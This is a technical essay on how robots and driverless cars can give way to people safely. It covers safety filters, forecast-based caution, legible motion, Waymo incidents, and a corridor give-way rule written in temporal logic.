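In *SHARP*, Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) describe the general rule, which they call shielding. It requires a set of safe situations and a fallback action, such as braking, that keeps the situation within that set whatever the person does within assumed limits. At each step, a safety filter checks the planner's proposed action. The robot carries out the action if no movement by the person within those limits could then take the situation outside the safe set. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback.

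The proof starts with the robot inside the safe set. If the filter approves the planner's action, the robot is still inside at the next step, because the filter has checked every permitted movement. If the filter rejects the action, the fallback is guaranteed to keep the robot inside. The same argument applies at every later step, so the robot never leaves the safe set.

The proof holds for any planner, even one that uses a bad forecast or none at all. It no longer applies if the fallback doesn't work as assumed, for example because a wet floor lengthens the braking distance, or if a person moves faster than the assumed limit or is missed by the sensors. Tian and colleagues state that their method assumes the positions and movements of both parties are accurately known at all times.

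If the corridor robot's filter runs ten times a second, the robot and the person can get 0.26 metres closer between checks, so the filter should approve another step at full speed only if they are at least 1.31 + 0.26 = 1.57 metres apart. At three checks a second, the minimum distance would be about 2.2 metres. A filter should therefore run more often than the planner, which is feasible because checking one action takes much less computation than planning a whole path.

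CoCoNav's final check lets the robot get closer to people than a worst-case filter would, but it doesn't cover someone who moves outside the margin around their forecast position.

### Robots that make no forecast

Some recent robots have no forecast of people's movement that a planner could misuse. Song, Le and colleagues (2026) describe *HUMAIN*, a neural network that turns camera images and a goal directly into a path for the robot. They first train a large "teacher" network, which also receives the positions of people's joints. They then train a small "student" network to imitate the teacher from images alone, so that it can pick up on posture and gait without tracking anyone. On average, HUMAIN did 29.8% better than earlier methods on measures of how well a network predicts the robot's path.

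Those measures show how closely the network's paths match recorded ones, which is weak evidence of safety. The network also doesn't output a probability that a person will step into the robot's way, so it has no stated confidence to calibrate.

A safety filter suits such a network because it needs nothing from the network except the proposed action. However, the filter also needs to know where people are, and the student network is meant for robots that cannot track people reliably or quickly enough. A developer could add a laser scanner and treat every nearby object as a person who might start walking. This would keep the proof simple but make the robot slow down for furniture. Recognizing furniture would avoid the slowdowns, but the filter would then depend on the recognition software never mistaking a person for furniture.

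### What a safe stop proves

The separation formula guarantees that the robot is at rest by the time the person reaches it. They can still touch, since a person walking at 1.6 m/s can always catch a robot whose top speed is 1 m/s. If the filter counted every contact as a failure, no position in a closed corridor would be safe, and the filter would constantly override the planner. Designers therefore have to count only contact with a robot that is moving, or moving faster than some low speed, which Lo and colleagues set at 0.3 m/s.

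A stationary robot is usually much less dangerous than a moving one, but it can still hurt people. A low delivery robot that stops just around a corner can trip people. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps pressing, and an arm holding a hot pan is dangerous even when it is still. In Scottsdale, a Waymo car stopped on a passenger's foot.

Stopping can also endanger people further away. Maxwell cites a CBS News report that an empty Waymo car stopped suddenly in the middle of a Denver street, setting off a chain-reaction crash among three human-driven cars. Police did not find the Waymo at fault and cited one of the drivers for following too closely. That assigns blame fairly, but a filter that checks only the person in front would classify the stop as safe despite the crash.

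The proof holds for any fallback that keeps the robot in the safe set, not just a stop. The robot could pull over before stopping, for example, or release its arm's grip. A designer can also define the safe set to exclude stopping on a railway crossing. Each addition makes the set harder to compute, and the designer has to think of the hazard beforehand.

### Allowing for fewer movements

Much of a worst-case filter's caution comes from guarding against movements that people hardly ever make. If people in recordings never step sideways faster than 0.5 m/s as they pass the corridor robot, the robot needs a gap of only 0.30 metres beside them, instead of 0.96. But the smaller gap also assumes that the next person will stay within the recorded range, which someone who trips will not do.

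Tian and colleagues make the range depend on how well a model fits the person's behaviour. Their main example is a driverless car joining a roundabout near a human driver, who might lead (take the space) or follow (make room). The software estimates how likely each movement is in each role and discards those below a small probability. The filter guards only against the range of steering and acceleration that remains. When the driver's behaviour stops fitting either role, the software lowers its confidence in the model, as in Fisac and colleagues' method, and the range widens until the filter again guards against everything the driver could physically do.

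In simulations and on recordings of real traffic, the filter was less conservative than filters that assume the worst case. It can fail if the driver behaves as expected for ten seconds and then swerves, because the software has discarded the swerve as improbable. By the time it considers the full range of behaviour again, the car may already be in a situation it cannot escape. The method therefore works best for people whose behaviour becomes unusual gradually.

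### Planning ahead for overrides

*SHARP* keeps the worst-case filter and changes the planner. An ordinary planner has no information about the filter, so it may steer the robot at full speed towards a place where the filter is likely to override it. The robot then brakes or swerves hard, which protects people but wastes time and can be uncomfortable for passengers. Hu and colleagues' planner accounts for the filter. For each plan, it considers a small set of likely movements by the other driver, calculates when the filter would intervene, and adds a penalty for those overrides. It also allows for what the software will learn from the driver's next movements.

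The corridor robot with an ordinary planner would approach a person near a doorway at 1 m/s and brake only when they were 1.57 metres apart. With this method, it might slow down earlier or move to the far side of the corridor if the forecast chance of the person turning was high enough.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on simulated overtaking, using drivers' paths from Waymo's public recordings. It improved the planner's overall performance score by at least 16% on average, compared with a planner that had the same forecasts but did not account for the filter. The recorded drivers could not react to the simulated car, and the tests did not include pedestrians.

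This seems the safest of the ways to reduce excess caution, because it adds no assumption about people to the proof. If the forecast is wrong, the robot slows unnecessarily or the filter overrides it more often, but the filter still guards against every permitted movement. The gain is limited, because planning ahead cannot help in a place so narrow that the filter must step in whatever the plan.

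### Reasoning about what the robot will learn

A filter can also be less cautious if it accounts for what the robot will soon learn. In *Deception Game*, a driverless car approaches someone crossing the road who may be walking at up to 2 m/s or riding a Segway at up to 8 m/s. A worst-case filter assumes throughout that the person could move at 8 m/s. But a few observations will usually show which it is, so a filter that anticipates them can often let the car keep going and still leave it time to react.

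The method guards only against movements that fit a type of person whose current probability, as estimated by the software, is at least a set threshold (20% in this test). If the probability that the person is riding a Segway falls below 20%, the filter stops guarding against movement at 8 m/s until the probability recovers. It does plan for the fact that the probability might recover, including when a rider starts slowly and then speeds up, which explains the method's name. The method assumes that nobody will move like a Segway rider while the estimated probability of one is below the threshold.

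The researchers ran 1,000 simulated crossings in which people respected this assumption and another 1,000 in which they could act like a type with a probability as low as 5%. A failure was a collision or leaving the road:

| Method | Failures, assumption holds | Time | Failures, assumption broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most probable type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Permanently discard improbable types | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
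| Guard against every type | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

The method was as safe as the worst-case filter and 1.5 seconds faster when the assumption held. When the assumption was wrong, the car failed in 3.3% of crossings, about as often as with the method that permanently discards improbable types.

The cost rule gives a rough idea of how reliable the assumption has to be. With the corridor's values, three seconds of delay cost 1 and harm costs 500, so saving 1.5 seconds is worth about 0.5, while a 3.3% failure rate costs 16.5. The faster method is worth using only if the assumption fails in fewer than about 0.1% of encounters. If harm costs 5,000, which is more realistic for a car, the limit is 0.01%. Hu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by testing the software on a large set of recordings, but those would need to include enough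 rare cases to measure a rate that low.

### Relying on the person to give way

People often change their plans because of a robot. If a robot arm reaches for one mug, the person beside it may take another. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) uses such reactions to make the robot faster. Its method, SLIDE, forecasts the person's movement separately for each plan the robot might follow. Its filter guards against the movements that are likely given the robot's plan, so the arm may reach for the mug first as long as it can still pull back if the person doesn't give way.

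They compared SLIDE with other controllers in 1,000 simulated trials, in which two arms reached for objects on the same table:

| Controller | Collisions | Reached an object within 15 s | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Simple short-term filter | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Forecast that ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
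| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE saved 0.7 seconds compared with the worst-case controller but had five more collisions in 1,000 trials, a difference that could be chance. If it isn't, SLIDE is the worse choice under the corridor's values, because raising the chance of harm by 0.5 percentage points counts as a loss of 2.5, while the time saved counts as a gain of about 0.2.

Even the worst-case controller collided in 14 trials. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, because the problem was far too large to solve exactly. The proven guarantee therefore applies to an ideal controller that the trained one only approximates. A developer who needs the guarantee could put a simple braking check around any of these controllers.

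The simulated person is also easy for the robot to influence. Pandya and colleagues programmed it to prefer a different kind of object from the robot's, and to switch when the robot seemed likely to take the same kind. Real people may be less accommodating, as the block-carrying experiment showed.

*Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method in which the robot tries to influence people only when they seem undecided. If a person's movement clearly fits one goal, the robot picks a goal of its own that won't disturb theirs. If the movement fits none of the listed goals, the software treats the person as hesitating, and the robot chooses the arrangement that minimises the total distance both must travel. In a trial with real users, the method improved how they worked with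 the robot. It keeps the probability of getting too close below a chosen limit, which is weaker than guarding against the worst case.

Using low confidence this way seems risky outside a shared task with a known list of goals. A person heading for a door missing from the robot's list would also fit none of the goals. This method would make the robot more assertive, whereas Fisac and colleagues' method would make it more cautious.

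### A fallen toddler in San Francisco

Two encounters with Waymo's driverless cars in 2026 show how much a safe stop depends on speed and on what the car can see. In the San Francisco case, the car had an open view. According to Maxwell, who relies partly on the San Francisco Chronicle, it had just set off from a stop sign when a two-year-old fell in the crosswalk. Her father, Ben Fisher, says he rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between her and the car, which stopped 4 metres away. Waymo says the car had detected them and stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

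A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within 4 metres from about 14 mph. A car that has just left a stop sign is often slower than that, so it could well have had room to stop throughout. But the 4 metres is the gap left after the car stopped, which is consistent with both accounts. If Fisher is right, the car may have braked for him and the stroller rather than for his daughter. Comparing the car's record of its speed and braking with the time when he moved would settle this.

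Fisher says the car appeared to signal that it was yielding, but he did not wait to find out whether it would stop. That was reasonable, because he could not check the car's stopping distance.

### A hidden child in Santa Monica

The Santa Monica collision happened at higher speed, and the child was out of sight until the last moment. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video, is more detailed than NHTSA's opening notice. According to the NTSB, the SUV was one of five cars queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The child, aged nine, got out of the last car and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that, according to police, she was outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty.

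The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. It braked but still hit her near its front right headlight. She did not need an ambulance.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, compared with under 6 mph for the car. If both figures are right, the car's faster reaction cut the energy of the impact by more than 80%. But in the comparison, the human driver is going as fast as the car when the child appears. A careful driver might have passed a queue of parents' cars more slowly.

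A small difference in speed would probably have mattered a great deal. Braking removes the same amount of squared speed over the same distance, so a car braking equally hard would have stopped before reaching her if it had started at or below:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

At 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, the car would have stopped before reaching her. It would also have arrived later, and she came from its left and was hit by its right side, so she had already crossed most of the car's width. This estimate relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed and assumes the car would have detected her at the same distance.

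A car can guard against hidden people by treating every gap between parked cars as a place where someone might run out. Suppose a child could emerge at 3 m/s from behind a car that is w metres to the side of the Waymo's path. The child needs w/3 seconds to reach the path. If the Waymo can pass the gap in that time, its front cannot hit the child, and otherwise it has to be able to stop before the gap. One or the other is always possible if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it covers in w/3 seconds:

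v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v × w/3, which is the same as v ≤ 2a × (w/3 − t)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car can travel at about 15 mph if the gap to the side is 2 metres, but only about 4 mph if it is 1 metre. Even at these speeds, the child could run into the side of the car. Walking pace is reasonable for a few hundred metres of a school street at drop-off time, but few cities would accept cars passing every row of parked vehicles that slowly.

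## Motion that shows people what the robot will do

Slowing or stopping for someone only helps if they can tell that the robot is letting them go first. Suppose the corridor robot stops beside a doorway and the person stops too. Both lose time without resolving the conflict, and if they then set off together, they are closer to each other than before. The cost rule for giving way doesn't account for this, because it includes only the robot's delay and is based on the assumption that giving way removes the risk.

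People settle who gives way through glances, the direction they face and small changes of path. A delivery robot has no face, so people have to work out what it will do mainly from how it moves.

### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Each maximises a different probability:

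- Legible motion maximises P(goal | motion), the probability of the true goal given the motion so far.
- Predictable motion maximises P(motion | goal), the probability of the motion given the goal.

Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. Most people expect a straight reach, but for much of the way the arm could be heading for either bottle. A reach that curves out to the right looks odder but shows the goal sooner.

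Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. If both bottles are equally likely beforehand, the observer's belief in the right-hand one is:

P(right | motion) = P(motion | right) / [P(motion | right) + P(motion | left)]

Say the start of the straight reach has a probability of 0.6 if the goal is the right-hand bottle and 0.5 if it is the left-hand one. The observer is only 55% sure that the goal is the right-hand bottle. If the curved reach has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02, the observer is 91% sure, although that movement is only a third as likely for that goal.

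The two kinds of motion are the same when the robot's efficient movement towards its goal would make no sense for any other goal. For example, a robot driving straight towards one end of a corridor is moving away from the other end.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned legibility into a score that software can maximise. The score is the average probability that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) uses a similar measure and warns that exaggerating a motion can make it more legible but less predictable.

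Maximising the score can make the movement more and more exaggerated. Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven levels of exaggeration on 297 people, who watched a dot move towards one of two goals. Moderate exaggeration helped, but exaggerating more didn't help further. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither goal. A robot that swings very wide to let someone past could confuse them in the same way.

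### How sure the observer is

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, model the observer's belief with this formula:

P(g | motion) = e^(−C(g)/λ) / Σ e^(−C(g′)/λ)

Here g is a possible intention, such as passing on the left, and C(g) is the cost of the observed motion if that is what the robot intends. A low cost means the motion fits the intention well. The sum runs over all the intentions the observer considers. The parameter λ stands for inattention. As it grows, the observer's belief approaches an even split among the intentions.

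The formula has the same form as the one Fisac and colleagues use to forecast people, with 1/λ in place of β. Here, though, the person draws conclusions about the robot.

With two intentions whose costs differ by 0.4, the observer's belief in the right one is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4/λ)):

- An attentive observer, with λ = 0.2, is 88% sure.
- A distracted observer, with λ = 2, is 55% sure, which is hardly better than guessing.

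Making the distracted observer 88% sure would take a cost difference of 4, ten times as large, and a corridor may not have room for that. If the cost is the distance in metres to a point on the left or right of a 2-metre-wide corridor, the difference can't exceed 2, and the distracted observer would be at most 73% sure. Goyal and colleagues have not yet estimated λ for real people, so these percentages only illustrate the model.

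### Showing a destination or a passing side

In most earlier work on legible navigation, robots showed where they were going. Goyal and colleagues argue that someone in a hallway mainly needs to know which side the robot will pass on. They tested this with 45 people in a mock hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Each participant walked back and forth, placing stickers on a pad at each end, while a slim Stretch robot approached them head-on.

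Everyone did the task with five versions of the robot's planner:

- **Destination:** the planner rewarded motion that made clear which end of the hallway the robot was heading for.
- **Fixed side:** the software picked left or right at random and steered the robot visibly to that side.
- **Adaptive side, by forecast:** the software forecast which side the person would take and steered the robot to the other.
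- **Adaptive side, by momentum:** the planner calculated which way the two were starting to move around each other and exaggerated it.
- **No signal:** the planner only avoided collisions and made progress.

Participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. The researchers also calculated how long before the closest approach the two were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart, and how much of the avoidance the robot did:

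| Planner | Competence | Discomfort | Passing settled beforehand | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive side, by momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side, by forecast | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

Both adaptive versions scored significantly higher on competence than the other three. For discomfort, the version that adapted by forecast differed significantly from the fixed-side and destination versions, and no other differences were significant. People's average acceleration, a measure of how abruptly they changed their movement, was lower with all three passing-side versions than with no signal or a destination signal.

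Participants already knew where the robot was going because it always drove to the other end, so it is unsurprising that showing the destination failed. Legible and predictable motion coincide in this case. The planner's reward kept the robot on a narrow path towards the far end, and one participant complained that the robot "ignored my location".

The results are weaker evidence that people could tell from the robot's motion where it was going. Participants gave similar answers for all five versions when asked whether they could tell this quickly and accurately. The researchers added the last two measures in the table afterwards, and a robot that moves aside early does well on both even if nobody interprets the movement. Some of the benefit may come from the robot doing more to get out of the way.

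The fixed-side version helps to separate these explanations. Its side was random, so the person and robot passed on the side people usually chose in only about half of encounters, compared with 76% with no signal and 81% with a destination signal. People still moved more smoothly around it than around the robot with no signal, so committing early seems to help even when the side is unconventional. However, participants rated the fixed-side version no higher than the robot with no signal.

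### When people are distracted

Goyal and colleagues repeated the task with 45 new participants, who listened to a recorded passage and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. They compared only the two adaptive versions and the one with no signal. The distracted participants reported about twice as much mental demand as the undistracted group and walked at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11 m/s.

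Participants' ratings no longer differed significantly between the planners, but their movement did. The person and robot were on course to pass comfortably 2.35 seconds before their closest approach with the momentum version, 1.78 seconds with the forecast version and 0.81 seconds with no signal. Average acceleration was lower with both adaptive versions than with no signal, but the difference was significant only for the momentum version. The robot did 24% of the avoidance with the momentum version, 23% with the forecast version and 20% with no signal.

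Legible motion improved coordination about equally for distracted and attentive people. The researchers had expected it to help distracted people more, but found no evidence that it did. The difference in acceleration between the momentum version and no signal looked larger for people who walked faster, but that interaction was not statistically significant.

These results are better than the 55% in the worked example would suggest, possibly because the participants were only mildly distracted, since 91% answered every question correctly. People may also respond to a robot moving aside without forming any belief about its intentions, as Goyal and colleagues suggest.

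The robot's top speed was only 0.33 m/s, so participants had little to fear from misreading it. Most were in their early twenties, and all came from a university population or a similarly young group. They met one robot at a time, repeatedly, and turned round when a gong sounded. Someone who comes round a corner and meets a faster robot for the first time may react differently.

### Showing that the robot is waiting

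Choosing a side doesn't help at a doorway with room for only one. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, showed 102 people videos of a robot approaching such a doorway at 0.7 m/s and letting the viewer go first. The robot yielded in one of five ways: stopping abruptly, slowing over the last metre, stopping and then backing up 10 centimetres, turning away, or turning repeatedly towards the doorway like a person nodding someone through.

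Backing up worked best. When the robot backed up, viewers understood in 85% of cases that they should go first, compared with 75% when it stopped abruptly. They also rated backing up as easier to understand than stopping, slowing or turning away. Slowing down did no better than stopping abruptly on any rating scale, which casts some doubt on the idea that people understand a slowdown without further explanation. But the robot began slowing only a metre from the doorway, and slowing earlier might have worked better.

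The robot gave way in all five test videos, so a viewer who always answered "me first" would have scored 100%. The 85% therefore doesn't show whether people can tell a robot that is giving way from one that isn't.

*Back-off* (2021) studied real encounters between 78 participants and a robot at a bottleneck. The robot either stopped and waited or backed off a short or long distance. In the second encounter, people got through more efficiently when the robot backed off a short distance than when it just stopped. By the third, none of the strategies delayed them much. A clear signal may therefore matter most where people rarely meet the robot, such as a hospital entrance.

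Reversing can also be dangerous, as the lawsuit over the Starship delivery robot illustrates. A robot should back up only if its sensors show that the space behind it is clear.

How a vehicle brakes also seems to matter. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) summarises preliminary results from tests of an automated shuttle with pedestrians, which researchers in Chemnitz and Berlin ran in July and August 2026. The braking manoeuvre and the final stopping position substantially affected how people experienced the encounter. Whether the shuttle appeared to be driving itself, under a driver's control or under remote control made no significant difference. The summary gives no figures and doesn't identify the best way to brake, so it gives designers little guidance yet.

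### Lights and displays

Vehicles can also signal with lights, text or images projected onto the road. Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, found that pedestrians crossed earlier and more confidently, and reported more trust, when a driverless vehicle had such a display. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), pedestrians often thought a vehicle slowing to let them pass had broken down. Projecting the vehicle's path onto the ground raised their trust, although some struggled to read the projection quickly when the vehicle changed what it was doing.

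Displays still appear to matter less than movement. Participants in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) rated a vehicle's speed, distance and yielding behaviour as more important to their decision to cross than any of its external signals. Their crossings also varied with whether the vehicle yielded, but hardly at all with its appearance.

Mercedes-Benz has approval in California and Nevada for turquoise marker lights, according to a source listed in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The lights show that a car is driving itself, but not whether it will stop for a pedestrian.

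### Signals that people trust too much

The main objection to clear signals is that people may rely on them when the robot is wrong. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues tested this in a walk-in simulator in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020). Participants knew that a light band on a driverless car came on to show that the car was going to stop. After 18 trials in which the light was correct, it came on but the car continued at 30 mph.

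Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. In the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove through with its light off, only four people were on the road. The light clearly drew people out, even though they could see that the car wasn't slowing. When the light gave the wrong signal again 13 trials later, five people were on the road, all from the group whose light normally came on a second after braking began and none from the group whose light normally came on a second before. The first failure had taught many of them to check the car's speed, but on a real road that failure could have killed them.

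A signal can mislead people even when nothing malfunctions. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give the example of a car that signals it is yielding to one pedestrian while another assumes the signal is for them. The corridor robot could also mislead a person by stopping because it forecasts that they will turn into a doorway. If the forecast changes and the robot sets off again just as the person steps in front of it, the robot has caused the conflict by appearing to yield.

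Displaying the software's confidence could make misplaced trust worse, because a real car with an overconfident forecaster could show 90% when the true figure was much lower. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 26 people cross in front of a simulated car that showed either "90%" or "20%" on its front. Several said they would wait at a low figure, though four mistook the percentage for the battery level. The researchers had invented both percentages, and the car always stopped.

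Luo and colleagues also tried showing doubt through movement. The car braked, sped up and braked again, more erratically when its supposed confidence was low. Some participants recognised hesitation, but others thought the system had an error or had changed its mind. A planner that slows down whenever confidence in the forecast falls and speeds up as soon as confidence recovers could produce much the same motion by accident. A robot that has slowed for someone should therefore generally stay slow until they have passed.

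An adaptive passing side carries the same risk because it depends on a forecast. In the hallway studies, the software assumed that people would continue at their current velocity. If someone drifts left to avoid a wet patch but means to return to the right, the robot steers to the side it predicts will be free, and the two end up on the same side. The clearer the robot's movement, the more confidently the person may act on it, even though it shows only what the robot plans to do, not whether the forecast behind that plan is right.

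At low speed there is usually time to correct the mistake. If the robot and the person are 3 metres apart and the person walks towards it at 1.4 m/s, a robot moving at 0.33 m/s has about 1.5 seconds before it must start braking to stop by the time they meet. At 1 m/s it has 0.75 seconds, enough for two more forecasts if it makes three a second. Adaptive motion's success in the hallway may therefore not carry over to faster robots.

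Signals are still useful, since people also get hurt when they can't tell what a vehicle will do. But the safety filter should never assume that the person will obey the signal. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* adds that displays should agree with the vehicle's movement, which lets people check one against the other. If a light comes on before the brakes do, people briefly can't make that check.

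### When to slow down instead

When the robot has little basis for predicting which way a person will go, slowing down early and visibly is a better signal than steering to one side. Slowing helps whichever way the person turns, even if they misread it or never look up from a phone, while steering helps only if they take the other side.

A robot that slows down to give way has to do so noticeably. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) calculates that a car yielding at a comfortable rate may give a pedestrian too little evidence that it is yielding. More pronounced slowing helps most when the gap is short enough to leave the pedestrian in doubt. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), simulated pedestrians start crossing sooner when a car brakes earlier and stops further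 away, with its initial speed unchanged. Both results come from models of pedestrians, so they need testing with real people.

If the corridor robot brakes at the last moment, it stops in half a second, which gives the person very little time to notice. If it brakes evenly from 1 m/s, starting 2 metres before the stopping point, it takes four seconds to stop but loses only a quarter of its speed in the first second. Braking firmly to half speed and then rolling slowly to a stop would probably be clearer, because the largest change comes first.

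When a robot and a person meet head-on, slowing down doesn't settle which side each will pass on. If the corridor is wide enough, the robot can slow down and keep to one side. When the forecast is doubtful, a fixed side is probably safer than an adaptive one, because the robot doesn't need to estimate the person's preference and won't switch sides as its estimate changes. In the hallway study, people rated the robot as somewhat less competent when it kept to a fixed side, but their acceleration was not significantly higher than with the adaptive versions.

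## Writing a rule for giving way and testing that a robot follows it

Testing whether a robot is "careful around people" requires a written rule that states what the robot must do, when, and how quickly. Laws on driverless vehicles mostly leave those details to the manufacturer. A rule for one robot in one corridor fits on half a page.

### A rule for the corridor robot

1. The robot must give way when a person is within 2.5 metres of it, or when the forecast gives a probability of at least 0.2% that somebody will enter its path.
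2. It gives way by stopping within 0.6 seconds.
3. It may set off again once neither condition has held for a full second.
4. After ten seconds at a standstill, it must either creep forward or back up at no more than 0.3 m/s, provided nobody is within 1.6 metres, or call a human operator.
5. If anyone presses its stop button, shouts "stop" or holds up a palm, it must stop within 0.6 seconds and stay stopped until a person releases it, whatever the forecast and however long that takes.

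The 2.5 metres is the sum of the worst-case separation at full speed (1.31 metres), an arm's reach, the tracking error and the distance the robot and a person can close between checks. The 1.6 metres is the same sum at 0.3 m/s. Both are calculated for people moving at no more than 1.6 m/s. For a child running at 3 m/s, the robot would need about 3.5 metres, so the developer has to state which people the rule covers. The 0.2% is the threshold from the cost rule.

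This rule is blunt, because it makes the robot stop for everyone who walks past in a 2-metre corridor, and slowing early did better than stopping in the earlier comparison. But a person walking at 1.4 m/s is out of range in under four seconds, so each stop delays the robot by about four and a half seconds. A hundred stops a day would take less than eight minutes in total.

The waiting limit was the hardest clause to get right. It can't require the robot to move after ten seconds, because somebody may be lying in front of it. It requires the robot to call an operator instead, which is always possible. The stop signal has no time limit, so anyone can immobilise the robot for no reason until the operator answers. That seems acceptable. A more serious weakness is that the 0.6 seconds only start once the software has recognised a shout or a gesture, which it may do late or not at all, so a physical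 button is much easier to test.

### The rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for stating what must happen over time. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is the version for measured quantities such as speed and distance. Software can check a robot's log against a statement in this notation.

Let d be the distance to the nearest person, p the highest forecast probability that anyone will enter the path, and v the robot's speed. T stands for the trigger, so T is true when d < 2.5 metres or p ≥ 0.002. The core of the rule is then:

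G( (T ∧ ¬w) → F≤0.6 (v = 0) )

G( start → (H≤1 ¬T) ∨ w )

G( s → F≤0.6 ( (v = 0) W r ) )

The remaining letters describe events. "Start" is true when the robot sets off from rest, s when someone gives a stop signal, r when a person releases the robot, and w while it is creeping or backing up under the waiting clause. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment of the run |
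| F≤0.6 | At some moment within the next 0.6 seconds |
| H≤1 | At every moment of the past second |
| A W B | A holds until B becomes true, and for ever if B never does |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be too |
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | And, or, not |

The first line requires the robot to stop within 0.6 seconds whenever the trigger is true, unless it is already creeping. The second allows it to set off only if the trigger has been false for one second or the waiting clause applies. The third keeps the robot still after a stop signal until somebody releases it. That line has no exception for w, so the signal overrides both the waiting clause and the forecast.

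Writing the rule this way exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in English. Under the first line alone, a robot could repeatedly move for half a second and stop for an instant until it reached a person's feet, without breaking the rule. The second line prevents this. Without "¬w", the first line would forbid the creeping that the waiting clause allows. Creeping needs its own line, which uses 1.6 metres and 0.25 seconds.

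The check also gives the margin by which the robot passed or failed. If a person comes within 2.5 metres at 12.0 seconds, the robot has until 12.6 seconds to come to rest. It passes by a tenth of a second if it is at rest by 12.5, and fails by the same amount if it comes to rest at 12.7. Developers can have software search thousands of simulated encounters for the smallest margin, which finds weak points much faster than random testing.

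### Distance, forecast or both

A trigger based on distance alone is the easiest to check. An inspector with a ceiling camera can measure when the person came within 2.5 metres and when the robot stopped, without access to the software. The trigger also works for robots like HUMAIN that make no forecast. Car regulators are starting to face the problem of checking software whose workings are hard to see. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an October 2026 paper from Japan on driving systems that use a single AI model for everything. The paper raises concerns that these systems' decisions are opaque and that the cause of an accident is hard to find.

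A robot that gives way based on distance stops unnecessarily for a nearby person leaning on a wall, but keeps going towards someone running at it from 4 metres away.

A trigger based on the forecast alone fixes both problems if the forecast is good. But testing the rule then shows only that the planner responds to the forecast as the rule requires. If the forecaster gives a 0.1% probability that a person will walk into the robot's path, and the person does, the robot can hit them without breaking the rule. Uber's software in Tempe forecast no conflict until 1.5 seconds before the impact, so a forecast-only rule would not have required the car to act before then. A developer using such a trigger also has to test the forecaster's calibration, which takes thousands of encounters.

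The corridor rule joins the distance trigger and the forecast trigger with "or". The robot has to stop at 2.5 metres however confident the forecast is, and the forecast can only make it stop sooner. Joining the triggers with "and" would let a confident forecast cancel the distance trigger, so the robot would lose its protection against a wrong forecast, even if it made fewer needless stops.

### Standards for robots

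ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, bases its rule on distance. Its 2025 edition includes the speed and separation monitoring from the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066. A robot that has stopped for someone may restart by itself once they have moved away. Whether the person behaves as expected makes no difference, as long as they move no faster than the rule assumes.

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, and is closer to the corridor robot's situation. It requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, including foreseeable misuse, and to reduce the risks. It sets no general distance at which a robot must give way, so how the robot responds to somebody behaving oddly depends on whether the manufacturer anticipated it.

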